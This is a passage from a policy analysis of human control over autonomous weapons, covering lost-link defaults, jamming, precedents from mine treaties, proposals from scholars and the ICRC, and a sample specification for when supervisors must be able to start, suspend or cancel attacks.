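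The weapon must also detect that it has lost contact. Radio links often drop out for a moment, so designers have to choose how long the link must be silent before the weapon treats it as lost. If they choose 20 seconds, a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers a kilometre before it reacts. A munition less than a kilometre from its target when jamming starts will hit it, even if it is programmed to abandon the attack when it loses contact.

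What happens after that depends on a default that people chose earlier. The munition can continue, hold, return, or destroy or neutralise itself.

If a munition continues its attack after losing its link to the operator, the enemy gains nothing from jamming, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack. The risk depends on whether the operator had already chosen a target. If the operator marked a particular tank ten seconds before the link failed, the munition only carries out a recent human decision. If it had not yet received a target and goes on to look for one, it makes the selection that the operator was supposed to make. A directive that only told designers to let an attack continue would permit both.

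With a hold default, a munition that loses contact circles until contact returns. This works well against brief interruptions and preserves the operator's choice. However, the munition uses fuel and remains exposed to enemy fire while it circles, and it needs a further default in case the jamming outlasts the fuel. Before launch, planners must also choose a holding area where a crash would do little harm.

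Returning saves an expensive munition and takes it away from civilians near the target. But when jamming cuts the data link, satellite navigation may also be disrupted, so the munition may not find its way back. If it does, it brings a live warhead towards friendly forces and may lead enemy observers to the launch site. Many single-use munitions cannot land safely.

A munition that destroys or neutralises itself when it loses its connection will not strike anyone later, but it may hurt people below when it explodes or falls. This default also gives the enemy an easy defence, since a jammer could bring down every munition that came within range. China's delegate told the expert group's final session that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when disconnected. China nevertheless wanted the text to require deactivation and self-destruction capabilities only "as needed". That is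 a much weaker condition than its 2022 position that people must be able to suspend weapons it considered acceptable at any time.

Armed forces can combine the default actions a munition takes when it loses contact with its operator. For example, it might hold for ten minutes, then fly to a disposal area, and neutralise itself if it cannot get there. This gives the operator time to restore contact, while determining in advance what the munition will do if contact is not restored. The sequence still depends on planners choosing the holding and disposal areas sensibly.

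### Jamming and the last stage of flight in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, jamming pushes designers towards the first of these defaults. Pilots fly many of the small attack drones there by radio, using live video from an onboard camera. Jammers near the target are most effective when the drone is close to them and far from its pilot. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, so pilots often lose contact in the last part of the flight.

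Developers responded to jamming with software that keeps a drone on course towards a target the pilot has already marked. This makes it harder to protect the target by jamming, but does not by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still decides what to strike.

However, the change lengthens the period in which nobody can call off the attack. With a good link, a finger on the controls and no need for permission, a pilot might turn away a drone flying at 50 metres a second within two seconds, or 100 metres. If the drone locks on 1,500 metres away and the link then fails, nobody can intervene for 30 seconds. That may be acceptable when the target is a tank in an empty field, but it is a long time on a village street or when the person in front of the drone is trying to surrender.

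Last-stage guidance can also lead to wider autonomy. If smoke or a building hides a marked lorry, the software has to find it again and may pick a similar lorry as the best match. If designers let the software search a wider area or choose the most valuable object in view, it moves from tracking a target towards selecting one. The drones in Operation Spiderweb already had some of this ability, since they could prioritise targets within groups that their pilots had selected.

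Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a guide to the law for Ukraine's forces, explains that Ukrainian military doctrine defines an unmanned system as one that can perform tasks autonomously, remotely or according to a pre-set plan. One drone could do all three on a single flight, following a programmed route to the front, taking a pilot's instructions as it approaches the target, and finishing the attack alone after the link fails.

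Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable can break and limits the drone's range, but it lets the pilot cancel the attack until very late. Where a cable is practical, an army cannot easily justify removing the pilot by saying that jamming left no alternative.

### "No link, no attack"

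One possible rule would forbid a weapon from striking whenever nobody can contact it. An important advantage is that a failed link would prevent a strike rather than leave people unable to stop one. Inspectors could also test compliance fairly easily by cutting the link and seeing what the weapon does.

The military objection is that the rule would let the enemy stop an attack with a jammer. Commanders would lose their munitions where they most needed them, against well-defended targets, and might turn to artillery or unguided rockets that harm more civilians. An army can locate jammers by their signals and attack them, but destroying them takes time and other weapons. The rule would also exclude weapons that cannot maintain a link even without jamming, such as many underwater weapons.

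The alternative is to rely on limits that people set before the attack. If one munition lost its link while searching an isolated quarry for 15 minutes, it would pose little additional danger, because the commander would already know what it could strike. A strict rule would protect no civilians there, only an enemy radar. The ICRC asks for supervision and timely intervention only "to the maximum extent feasible".

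Limits set in advance are a much less convincing safeguard when twelve munitions are searching inhabited country until noon. They will keep every munition inside the 400 square kilometres and end the attack on time, but they do not protect the refugees between 10:00 and noon. If commanders considered the attack safe enough to begin partly because a supervisor could stop it, losing the link also removes one of their reasons for thinking so.

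The strongest version of the rule would therefore apply to new engagements. After losing contact, a munition could finish a strike on a target that a person had recently approved. It could select another target only if the commander had assessed and authorised the search on the assumption that nobody would be able to intervene. Under the illustrative 90 per cent standard used earlier, that authorisation would last about 13 minutes after the last check in the busy area, so a munition there would soon have to hold or leave. Over the quiet area of empty desert, it would last ten hours, so a munition could complete its mission despite the jamming.

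Under this compromise, a person who approved a target 20 seconds before the link failed still cannot withdraw the approval if a child appears. The compromise also depends on honest estimates of how quickly an area changes, and an army under pressure will be tempted to describe a busy area as quiet. But it would let commanders use the weapon under jamming without allowing it to search indefinitely after supervision is lost.

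### What mine law managed to measure

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 contains what would now be called a lost-link rule for unanchored mines. In the text published by the US State Department, such a mine must become safe, without further orders, within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.

The same article also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. Similar rules for loitering munitions would require one to become harmless if it strayed outside its search area or missed in its dive. Under another article, if mines were no longer under surveillance, the side that laid them had to notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed. An army that lost contact with a munition over a populated area could likewise warn the people there.

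The one-hour limit for drifting mines is too long for flying munitions. A mine may drift a few kilometres in an hour, while a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 180 kilometres. A useful limit for a munition would probably be in seconds or minutes.

The Convention was also limited in scope, because it applied only if all the belligerents were parties. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, the Convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it effectively excludes modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. The article nevertheless concludes that the Convention influenced customary law on sea mines. Drafters of a rule on autonomous weapons could reduce the risk of excluding newer technology by referring to the loss of human control instead of a particular sensor or kind of radio.

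Amended Protocol II set more precise standards in 1996. At least 90 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for instance by artillery or aircraft, must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in every thousand activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

The two mechanisms make the stricter figure easier to achieve. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, and the backup fails independently in one mine in a hundred, both fail in one mine in a thousand. The two mechanisms also make testing more practical. To be 95 per cent confident that a mechanism fails no more than one time in ten, engineers need 29 tests without a failure. For one in a hundred they need 299, and for one in a thousand almost 3,000. Testing two independent mechanisms can therefore provide good evidence of a very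 low combined failure rate after a few hundred tests. The calculation does not hold if both mechanisms depend on the same battery or clock.

The protocol also treats supervision and automatic limits as partial substitutes. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they mark and fence the area, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear it before they leave. If enemy action forces them out, they need not monitor or clear the area until they regain control of it. But remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must always have both mechanisms, even in monitored areas. A loitering munition over enemy territory resembles remotely delivered mines more than fenced ones, which is an argument against letting its users choose between a stop command and a timer.

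Governments accepted the figures partly because they had time to adapt. A state could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already produced, if it met weaker requirements in the meantime. The 1907 Convention had only required states to convert their mines "as soon as possible". Amended Protocol II entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty register for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Numerical standards for weapons can therefore gain wide acceptance, even under a convention that works by consensus.

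The precedent is weaker for weapons aimed at vehicles and equipment. For remotely delivered mines of that kind, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rate. The American proposal on deactivation borrowed from this provision. The ICRC's standard for weapons that nobody can stop apparently did too, since it repeats much of the wording, but it omits the feasibility qualification.

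States later tried to agree on limits to the "active life" of mines other than anti-personnel mines. A United Nations paper from 2006 records that the issue was left out of the first set of provisions because no consensus was in sight. The options were to bind every party, let each party accept or reject the obligation, or put the limits in a non-binding annex. Drafters working on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 may face the same choice, since munitions that seek out radars and tanks are closer to anti-vehicle mines than to the anti-personnel mines for which states accepted figures.

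Even a strict failure rate would address only part of the problem. The mine standards limit how long a weapon stays dangerous after its users no longer need it, but they do not reduce the danger while it is working as intended. Suppose an army sends out a munition that targets soldiers and is certain to destroy itself at noon. At 11:40 a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and five seconds later the munition hits him. A more reliable timer would not have saved him, because the munition was not due to destroy itself for another 20 minutes.

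## Proposed requirements for each point of intervention

The experts who will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 can draw on mine law and on the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons that researchers, the Red Cross and campaign groups have been publishing since 2013. These groups largely agree on how an attack should start but differ over how closely people should monitor it. Their proposals are vaguest about how people should stop it.

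### Requirements at the start

The 2013 report in which Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" listed three elements, which the Modern War Institute quotes: information, action and accountability. The people planning and operating the weapon need to know about the target area, the mission's objectives, the effects of the attack and the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target. An operator must then take a positive action to start the attack. A strict reading of the requirement about specific objects would exclude most autonomous weapons, because nobody knows what they will strike until after activation. None of the three elements includes a way to stop an attack.

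In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) also require a person to start the attack while the information behind the decision is still relevant. An expiry on the authorisation serves the same purpose. They place the decision at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so approving a campaign does not give a general control of the attacks within it. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of a single attack may be or how long it may last. Twelve strikes on radars across 400 square kilometres might therefore count as one attack that needs one order, or as twelve attacks that each need their own.

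The International Committee for Robot Arms Control sets the highest standard. Its guidelines, which Sharkey wrote, require "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when a commander or operator starts a specific attack. Asaro, speaking for the committee in March 2019, demanded this awareness for "each and every attack". Armed forces often lack this awareness even when they use ordinary weapons, such as when an F-16 pilot bombs a compound through thick cloud.

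*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) reviews proposals from 2013 to 2021 and arranges their common elements in the order a commander would use them. The commander first learns how the weapon works, what the setting is like and how the two will interact. The commander then decides whether to use an autonomous weapon at all, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control. If one is used, the commander limits the targets, the area and the time. These steps let the commander predict the weapon's effects, so others can hold the commander responsible for them.

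The order matters because a commander can use a later step to make up for a weakness in an earlier one. For example, a commander without recent photographs of a village can exclude it from the search area or choose another weapon. But nearly everything in Kwik's sequence happens before activation, so the sequence helps little with changes that nobody foresaw.

### Requirements while the attack runs

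The robot arms control committee also wants people to be mentally engaged in every attack, with enough time to deliberate about each target and the ability to react to unexpected changes. These conditions would rule out almost all weapons that select their own targets.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) allows more variation. This joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC drew on a workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. It sorts control into limits on the weapon, measures that shape the setting, and interaction between people and the weapon. Measures that shape the setting include closing an area to civilian ships and aircraft, or putting up barriers and warning signs on land.

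An army would combine all three kinds of control and tighten one when another is weak. For example, if jamming might prevent supervision, commanders should rely more on a narrow target profile and a fail-safe. The experts found no single combination that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues think that some weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in limited circumstances, but that weapons aimed at people would probably always need close human involvement. They do not specify how much smaller the search area must be to make up for a missing supervisor, so an army could remove supervision and shrink the area only slightly.

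In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a strict default to prevent such trades. Their longer article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), returns to this default after setting out three roles for the human. A person must catch mistakes that the machine's own safeguards miss ("fail-safe actor"), be someone a court can hold criminally responsible ("accountability attractor"), and make the decisions that affect people's lives, because a machine is not a moral agent ("moral agency enactor").

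To secure these roles, they propose "if-then" rules that set one of Sharkey's five levels of control for each kind of use. By default, a person must select the target or choose it from a list. States could agree on exceptions:

| If | Then, at least |
|---|---|
| People chose the target during planning | A person approves the strike after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| The targets are people or crewed objects, in a setting without civilians | A person approves each strike |
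| The weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells | A person supervises and can veto |
| The weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm | A strong reason to keep the default |

Attacks with no human role after activation would be prohibited unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the targeting decisions are still reliably a person's. The default prohibition is the most useful part of the scheme because it covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The ICRC takes the opposite approach and proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, while permitting all others within limits.

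The three roles do not all require a person at the same time. The fail-safe role, catching mistakes during an attack, requires someone who can act after activation. But a court could hold the commander who activated the weapon responsible even if nobody could stop it afterwards. Kwik argues this on the grounds that a commander who recklessly chose the wrong weapon or set poor limits has caused the violation. The case for supervision therefore depends mainly on the fail-safe role.

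A similar problem affects "tracking and tracing", a theory published in 2018 by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it (tracing). The theory can help designers judge a whole system of people and machines, but neither condition specifies a moment for intervention, so drafters cannot derive a deadline from it. A munition that reliably avoided civilians could satisfy tracking by itself, and the commander's decision at 06:00 could satisfy tracing. Kwik lists the two philosophers among those who object to treating a live link as a strict legal requirement.

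### Requirements for stopping

Sharkey's guidelines require "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" but do not define "rapid". Roff and Moyes ask for a capacity for timely intervention, where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. Nobody can act within a picosecond, so they allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human". Russia's working papers also allow another machine to intervene.

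In 2019 the ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". It now proposes requiring them only to the maximum extent feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. The later wording is more realistic about underwater weapons and jamming, but armies can more easily argue under it that stopping an attack was not feasible.

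Kwik calls control through a live data link "linked control". It was the only element in the review that some authors actively opposed, and Kwik leaves open whether the law requires it. Article 36 says officials who review new weapons should ask whether a commander can deactivate the weapon or change its instructions after activation, and whether the weapon sends back enough information for an informed decision. The group acknowledges that these questions do not establish clear lines.

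| Proposal | Start | During | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Information and a positive human action | No separate element | No separate element |
| Roff and Moyes | Human order for each attack, on information that is still relevant | Feedback from weapon to user | Timely intervention by a person, process or system |
| Sharkey | Full awareness of the target area | Active participation and time to deliberate | Rapid suspension or abortion |
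| Boulanin and colleagues | Limits on weapon and setting | Supervision that varies with the context | Human intervention and automatic fail-safes |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Human selects or chooses the target by default | Approval or veto in agreed exceptions | Refusal of approval, or a veto |
| Kwik | Knowledge, choice of weapon and limits | Live link, if the law requires one | Intervention through that link |

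None of these proposals sets a time by which an order to stop must take effect, and they offer little on how to test whether a crew could give the order soon enough.

### A sample specification

The table below illustrates what a more complete rule might contain. It combines parts of these proposals with the evidence on supervision and delays. No government or organisation has proposed it in this form.

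| | Start | Let continue | Suspend | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named commander | A supervisor, before each strike | Any supervisor, without asking permission | Any supervisor or the commander |
| What they must know | What can match the target profile, who is in the area and how the weapon can fail | What is beside the target now, from a source other than the sensor reading that matched | Where the weapon can wait, and for how long | Where the weapon will come down, and which weapons have confirmed the order |
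| By when they must be able to act | Before activation, while the last survey of the area is still reliable | Before the weapon commits to the strike | In time to prevent the next strike, up to a stated point of no return | In time to prevent the next strike, up to a stated point of no return |
| What happens by default | The weapon stays inactive, and begins no strike after the authorisation expires | The weapon holds its fire | The attack stays suspended until a person orders it to resume | After losing its link, the weapon may finish an approved strike but selects no new target, then neutralises itself in a planned place |
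| What record or test proves it | A signed record of the profile, area, period, number of strikes and last survey | A log of what the supervisor saw and decided, and exercises with planted errors | Timed exercises with real crews under jamming | Trials in which testers cut the link |

An army would have to fill in the figures for each type of weapon, such as the point of no return and the number of seconds its crews need.

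The specification allows a weapon to operate autonomously, without waiting for approval, in only two exceptional cases. The first is a closed search, in which the commander can identify each object likely to trigger the weapon and explain why striking it would remain lawful until the authorisation expires. Such a search would not need a supervisor and could continue without a communications link. The second is defence against incoming missiles, rockets and shells that would get through while the weapon waited for approval, provided that a person can halt its fire. Neither exception applies to target profiles that match people.

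This is slightly more permissive than Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, because it lets software propose a single target for approval. Approval helps little when supervisors have only information from the weapon itself, so requiring a separate source matters more than what the level of control is called.

### A ship under missile attack

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would arrive in 67 seconds, which might leave time for a trained operator to approve the defensive fire. One travelling at 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, would arrive in 12 seconds, too soon for an operator who needed 20 seconds to notice, understand and decide.

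The specification permits automatic fire in the second case. The key decision is then the captain's choice to switch the gun to automatic. To make it, the captain needs to know about the threat and any friendly or civilian aircraft nearby. The authorisation might lapse after 30 minutes unless the captain renews it. An operator beside the controls must be able to stop the gun at any time.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings when attacks are too fast for people to supervise well. On the open sea, the navy could warn civilian aircraft to stay away. In a busy strait it may not be able to clear the airspace, so the target profile should exclude anything that flies like an airliner. The gun should also wait for approval whenever there is time.

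The specification forbids firing automatically at crewed aircraft and boats, or routinely leaving the gun in automatic mode. A navy would demonstrate compliance by logging each mode change and running exercises that include false tracks and friendly aircraft.

### A loitering munition sent against radars

The 15-minute search of an isolated quarry described earlier meets the test for a closed search, so the specification permits a Harpy to work alone there, even though nobody can recall the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally see loitering as a reason for more control, but this case may fit the narrow exception they allow for tightly limited attacks.

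Over an empty desert, the authorisation could last for the Harpy's whole flight. But Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that an enemy can quickly move a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to one near a school or hospital. The commander must therefore exclude from the search area every town that a radar could reach, even if no radar is there at launch.

Twelve munitions searching an inhabited area until noon do not meet the test. Under the specification, a supervisor would have to approve each munition's strike, based on a current view of the radar's surroundings. A Harpy without a data link cannot receive that approval, so the army could not use it there. It could use Harops, because their operators could refuse a strike if refugees arrived.

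If the enemy jams the link over an inhabited area, the specification would stop the munitions from searching for new radars. The army would then have to use a different weapon, attack the jammer first or leave some radars alone.

### A group of drones hunting vehicles

The hardest of the three cases is a group of 20 drones that share data and search a road network for enemy vehicles. A profile that matches military lorries would also match civilian ones, so the specification requires approval for every vehicle.

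At the illustrative workload used earlier, a group of this size would need at least two supervisors. With two, the supervisor would decide an average of 40 seconds after a match. In that time a lorry travelling at 15 metres a second covers 600 metres, so the drone must follow it and keep sending a current picture.

Boulanin and colleagues cite a much more demanding formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots. It requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and an additional safety officer. With one payload per drone, 20 drones would need 41 people, and the army would lose most of the labour savings expected from a swarm. The right number probably depends on the drones and the terrain. Under the specification, the army would have to establish it in exercises in which some of the matches are civilian vehicles, and launch only as many drones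 as its supervisors can handle.

Cancelling an attack is harder with a group of drones, because one may receive the order while another still lists the vehicle as a target. An approval should therefore expire on each drone after, say, 60 seconds unless a supervisor's station refreshes it. A drone that misses the order because of jamming would then drop the target within a minute. Testers could check this by disconnecting one drone, cancelling a target and watching whether that drone still attacks.

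In a closed search, the drones could attack without a person approving each strike, for instance against a tank column that reconnaissance had filmed in an empty valley a few minutes earlier. If the tanks scattered towards a village, the authorisation would end. A tank crew might still try to surrender, and the drones might not recognise it. Artillery carries the same risk, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept it from the drones, since they want a person to approve any strike on a crewed vehicle. States would have to decide whether to follow them.

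| Use | Permits | Restricts | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Automatic fire at fast missiles during a threat | Use near civilian or friendly aircraft | Automatic fire at crewed aircraft and boats |
| Munition against radars | Unsupervised search of a quarry or empty desert | Search of inhabited country, with approval for each strike | Unsupervised search of inhabited country |
| Drones against vehicles | Short attack on a known tank column away from civilians | Search of roads, with approval and enough supervisors | Unsupervised search for lorries, or for tanks among civilians |

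### Whether one rule can cover many weapons

The three cases produce very different results, which partly answers the objection that fixed rules cannot suit every weapon. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) point out that control is a matter of degree and varies with the setting and with the abilities of the people and systems available. The specification allows for this by fixing only the questions and the default, so the figures can differ from case to case.

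The objection is stronger against the exceptions. Commanders and lawyers would disagree over whether a valley is empty enough for a closed search, and no table can settle that. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states agree on each exception internationally. In a body that works by consensus, one government could then block an exception that all the others consider reasonable, such as one for a new kind of missile defence. Drafters could reduce this problem by writing the obvious exceptions into the instrument and requiring states to notify the others when they rely on one. The exceptions do require judgement, but that does not justify leaving the questions unanswered.

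### The burden on forces that obey the law

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. The ICRC describes the same fear about anti-personnel mines, which military powers are reluctant to give up before their potential adversaries do. Hua (2020) goes further in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that human control may become unnecessary for legal compliance, or even harmful to it.

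Hua's argument would be strong if machines made the same kinds of mistakes as people, but fewer of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini dispute that the mistakes are alike. They note that researchers have induced image-recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily catch. A supervisor with a separate view may therefore make a weapon safer even if it is already more accurate than soldiers on average. If trials showed that supervisors of a particular weapon caused more civilian deaths than they prevented, states should allow an exception for that weapon. The trials would have to use realistic civilian traffic, and the army that wants to remove the supervisor should have to prove its case.

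The specification limits the military disadvantage by exempting defence against fast missiles, where delay is most dangerous. Human selection of targets can also make a weapon more useful. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets within an area designated by its operator. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that let people select targets with a laser. An army that already restricts its use of force near civilians loses less from a rule than it might appear.

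In populated areas under heavy jamming, a force that follows the specification will still forgo attacks that an enemy would carry out, and its own soldiers may die as a result. The law of war already requires comparable sacrifices, since one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. Governments can reasonably disagree about how much more sacrifice to accept, particularly when they expect to defend their own territory.

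### Checking compliance from outside

Two drones may differ only in their software, with one waiting for approval to attack and the other attacking by itself. An inspector cannot tell them apart from the outside, and a state can change the software after the inspector leaves. This makes autonomous weapons harder to verify than missiles or warships, which inspectors can at least count.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The ICRC holds that states must repeat this review when new software or machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. But each state reviews its own weapons by its own standards. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that these standards can also change over time, so a weapon that fails a review today may pass a later one. They want a treaty to include verification procedures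 and obligations to share information, and suggest that states notify each other of proposed exceptions and give their reasons. Other states would learn a government's official position from these notices, but would still need another way to find out what its soldiers do.

If states let them, outside inspectors could also choose munitions at random, watch a crew launch them on a test range, order a stop and cut the link. If one munition in ten lacked a working stop function, a sample of 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the faulty munitions. These tests would show that the weapons can stop, but not that an army uses the function in combat.

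Investigators need records of each attack. Each weapon or control station could record its activation, the limits in force, the images the supervisor saw and the time of every order. The army could promptly give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator could then confirm that the log had not changed since the deposit. The fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents, so the army could keep its tactics secret unless an investigation required the file. However, the army could falsify the data before depositing the fingerprint, lose the records of an embarrassing attack or refuse to hand them over. A munition that destroys itself also leaves only the data it transmitted, and jamming may have blocked the last part of the transmission.

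The objection is therefore largely right about enforcement between enemies. No inspection that states are likely to accept could prove during a war that every strike had a supervisor. But outsiders cannot check most proportionality assessments in advance either, and armies still train, plan and sometimes prosecute their own members under the proportionality rule. A testable specification would at least help commanders, national courts and allies who share weapons. It would also prevent an army from claiming after a disaster that its duty to keep records had been unclear.

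### False reassurance

A stop function may lead commanders to approve attacks they would otherwise refuse. Suppose a commander accepts at most a 2 per cent chance that an attack will harm civilians. If the commander believes supervisors will prevent 80 per cent of such harm, an attack with an initial risk of 10 per cent seems acceptable. If supervisors in fact prevent only 40 per cent, the remaining risk is 6 per cent, three times the commander's limit.

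A strong argument against requiring only that a weapon "can be deactivated" is that its supervisor may be unable to deactivate it in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as attacking weapons get faster, supervisors could be left with only an "illusion" of control. Boulanin and colleagues write that supervision is "not a panacea" and should not be the only safeguard. A supervisor who never had a real chance to intervene may even take the blame for a decision made by designers or senior officers.

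The best remedy is to let commanders rely on supervision only as far as exercise results justify. If crews stopped 40 per cent of the harmful strikes that testers planted, a commander who had to keep the risk of a harmful strike within 2 per cent could accept a risk of about 3.3 per cent before supervision. Until a crew had results for the same weapon and workload, the commander would have to assess the attack as if nobody could stop it. The log should also show how long the supervisor had to intervene and what was on the screen, so that investigators can tell whether the supervisor was careless or the task was impossible.

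Exercises will probably overstate what crews achieve in war, because participants expect planted errors, sleep better and know they are not under fire. An army could allow for this by halving the measured rate, although nobody knows whether that is the right correction. Where the evidence is poor, limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter period protects civilians more reliably than supervision, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the danger in time.
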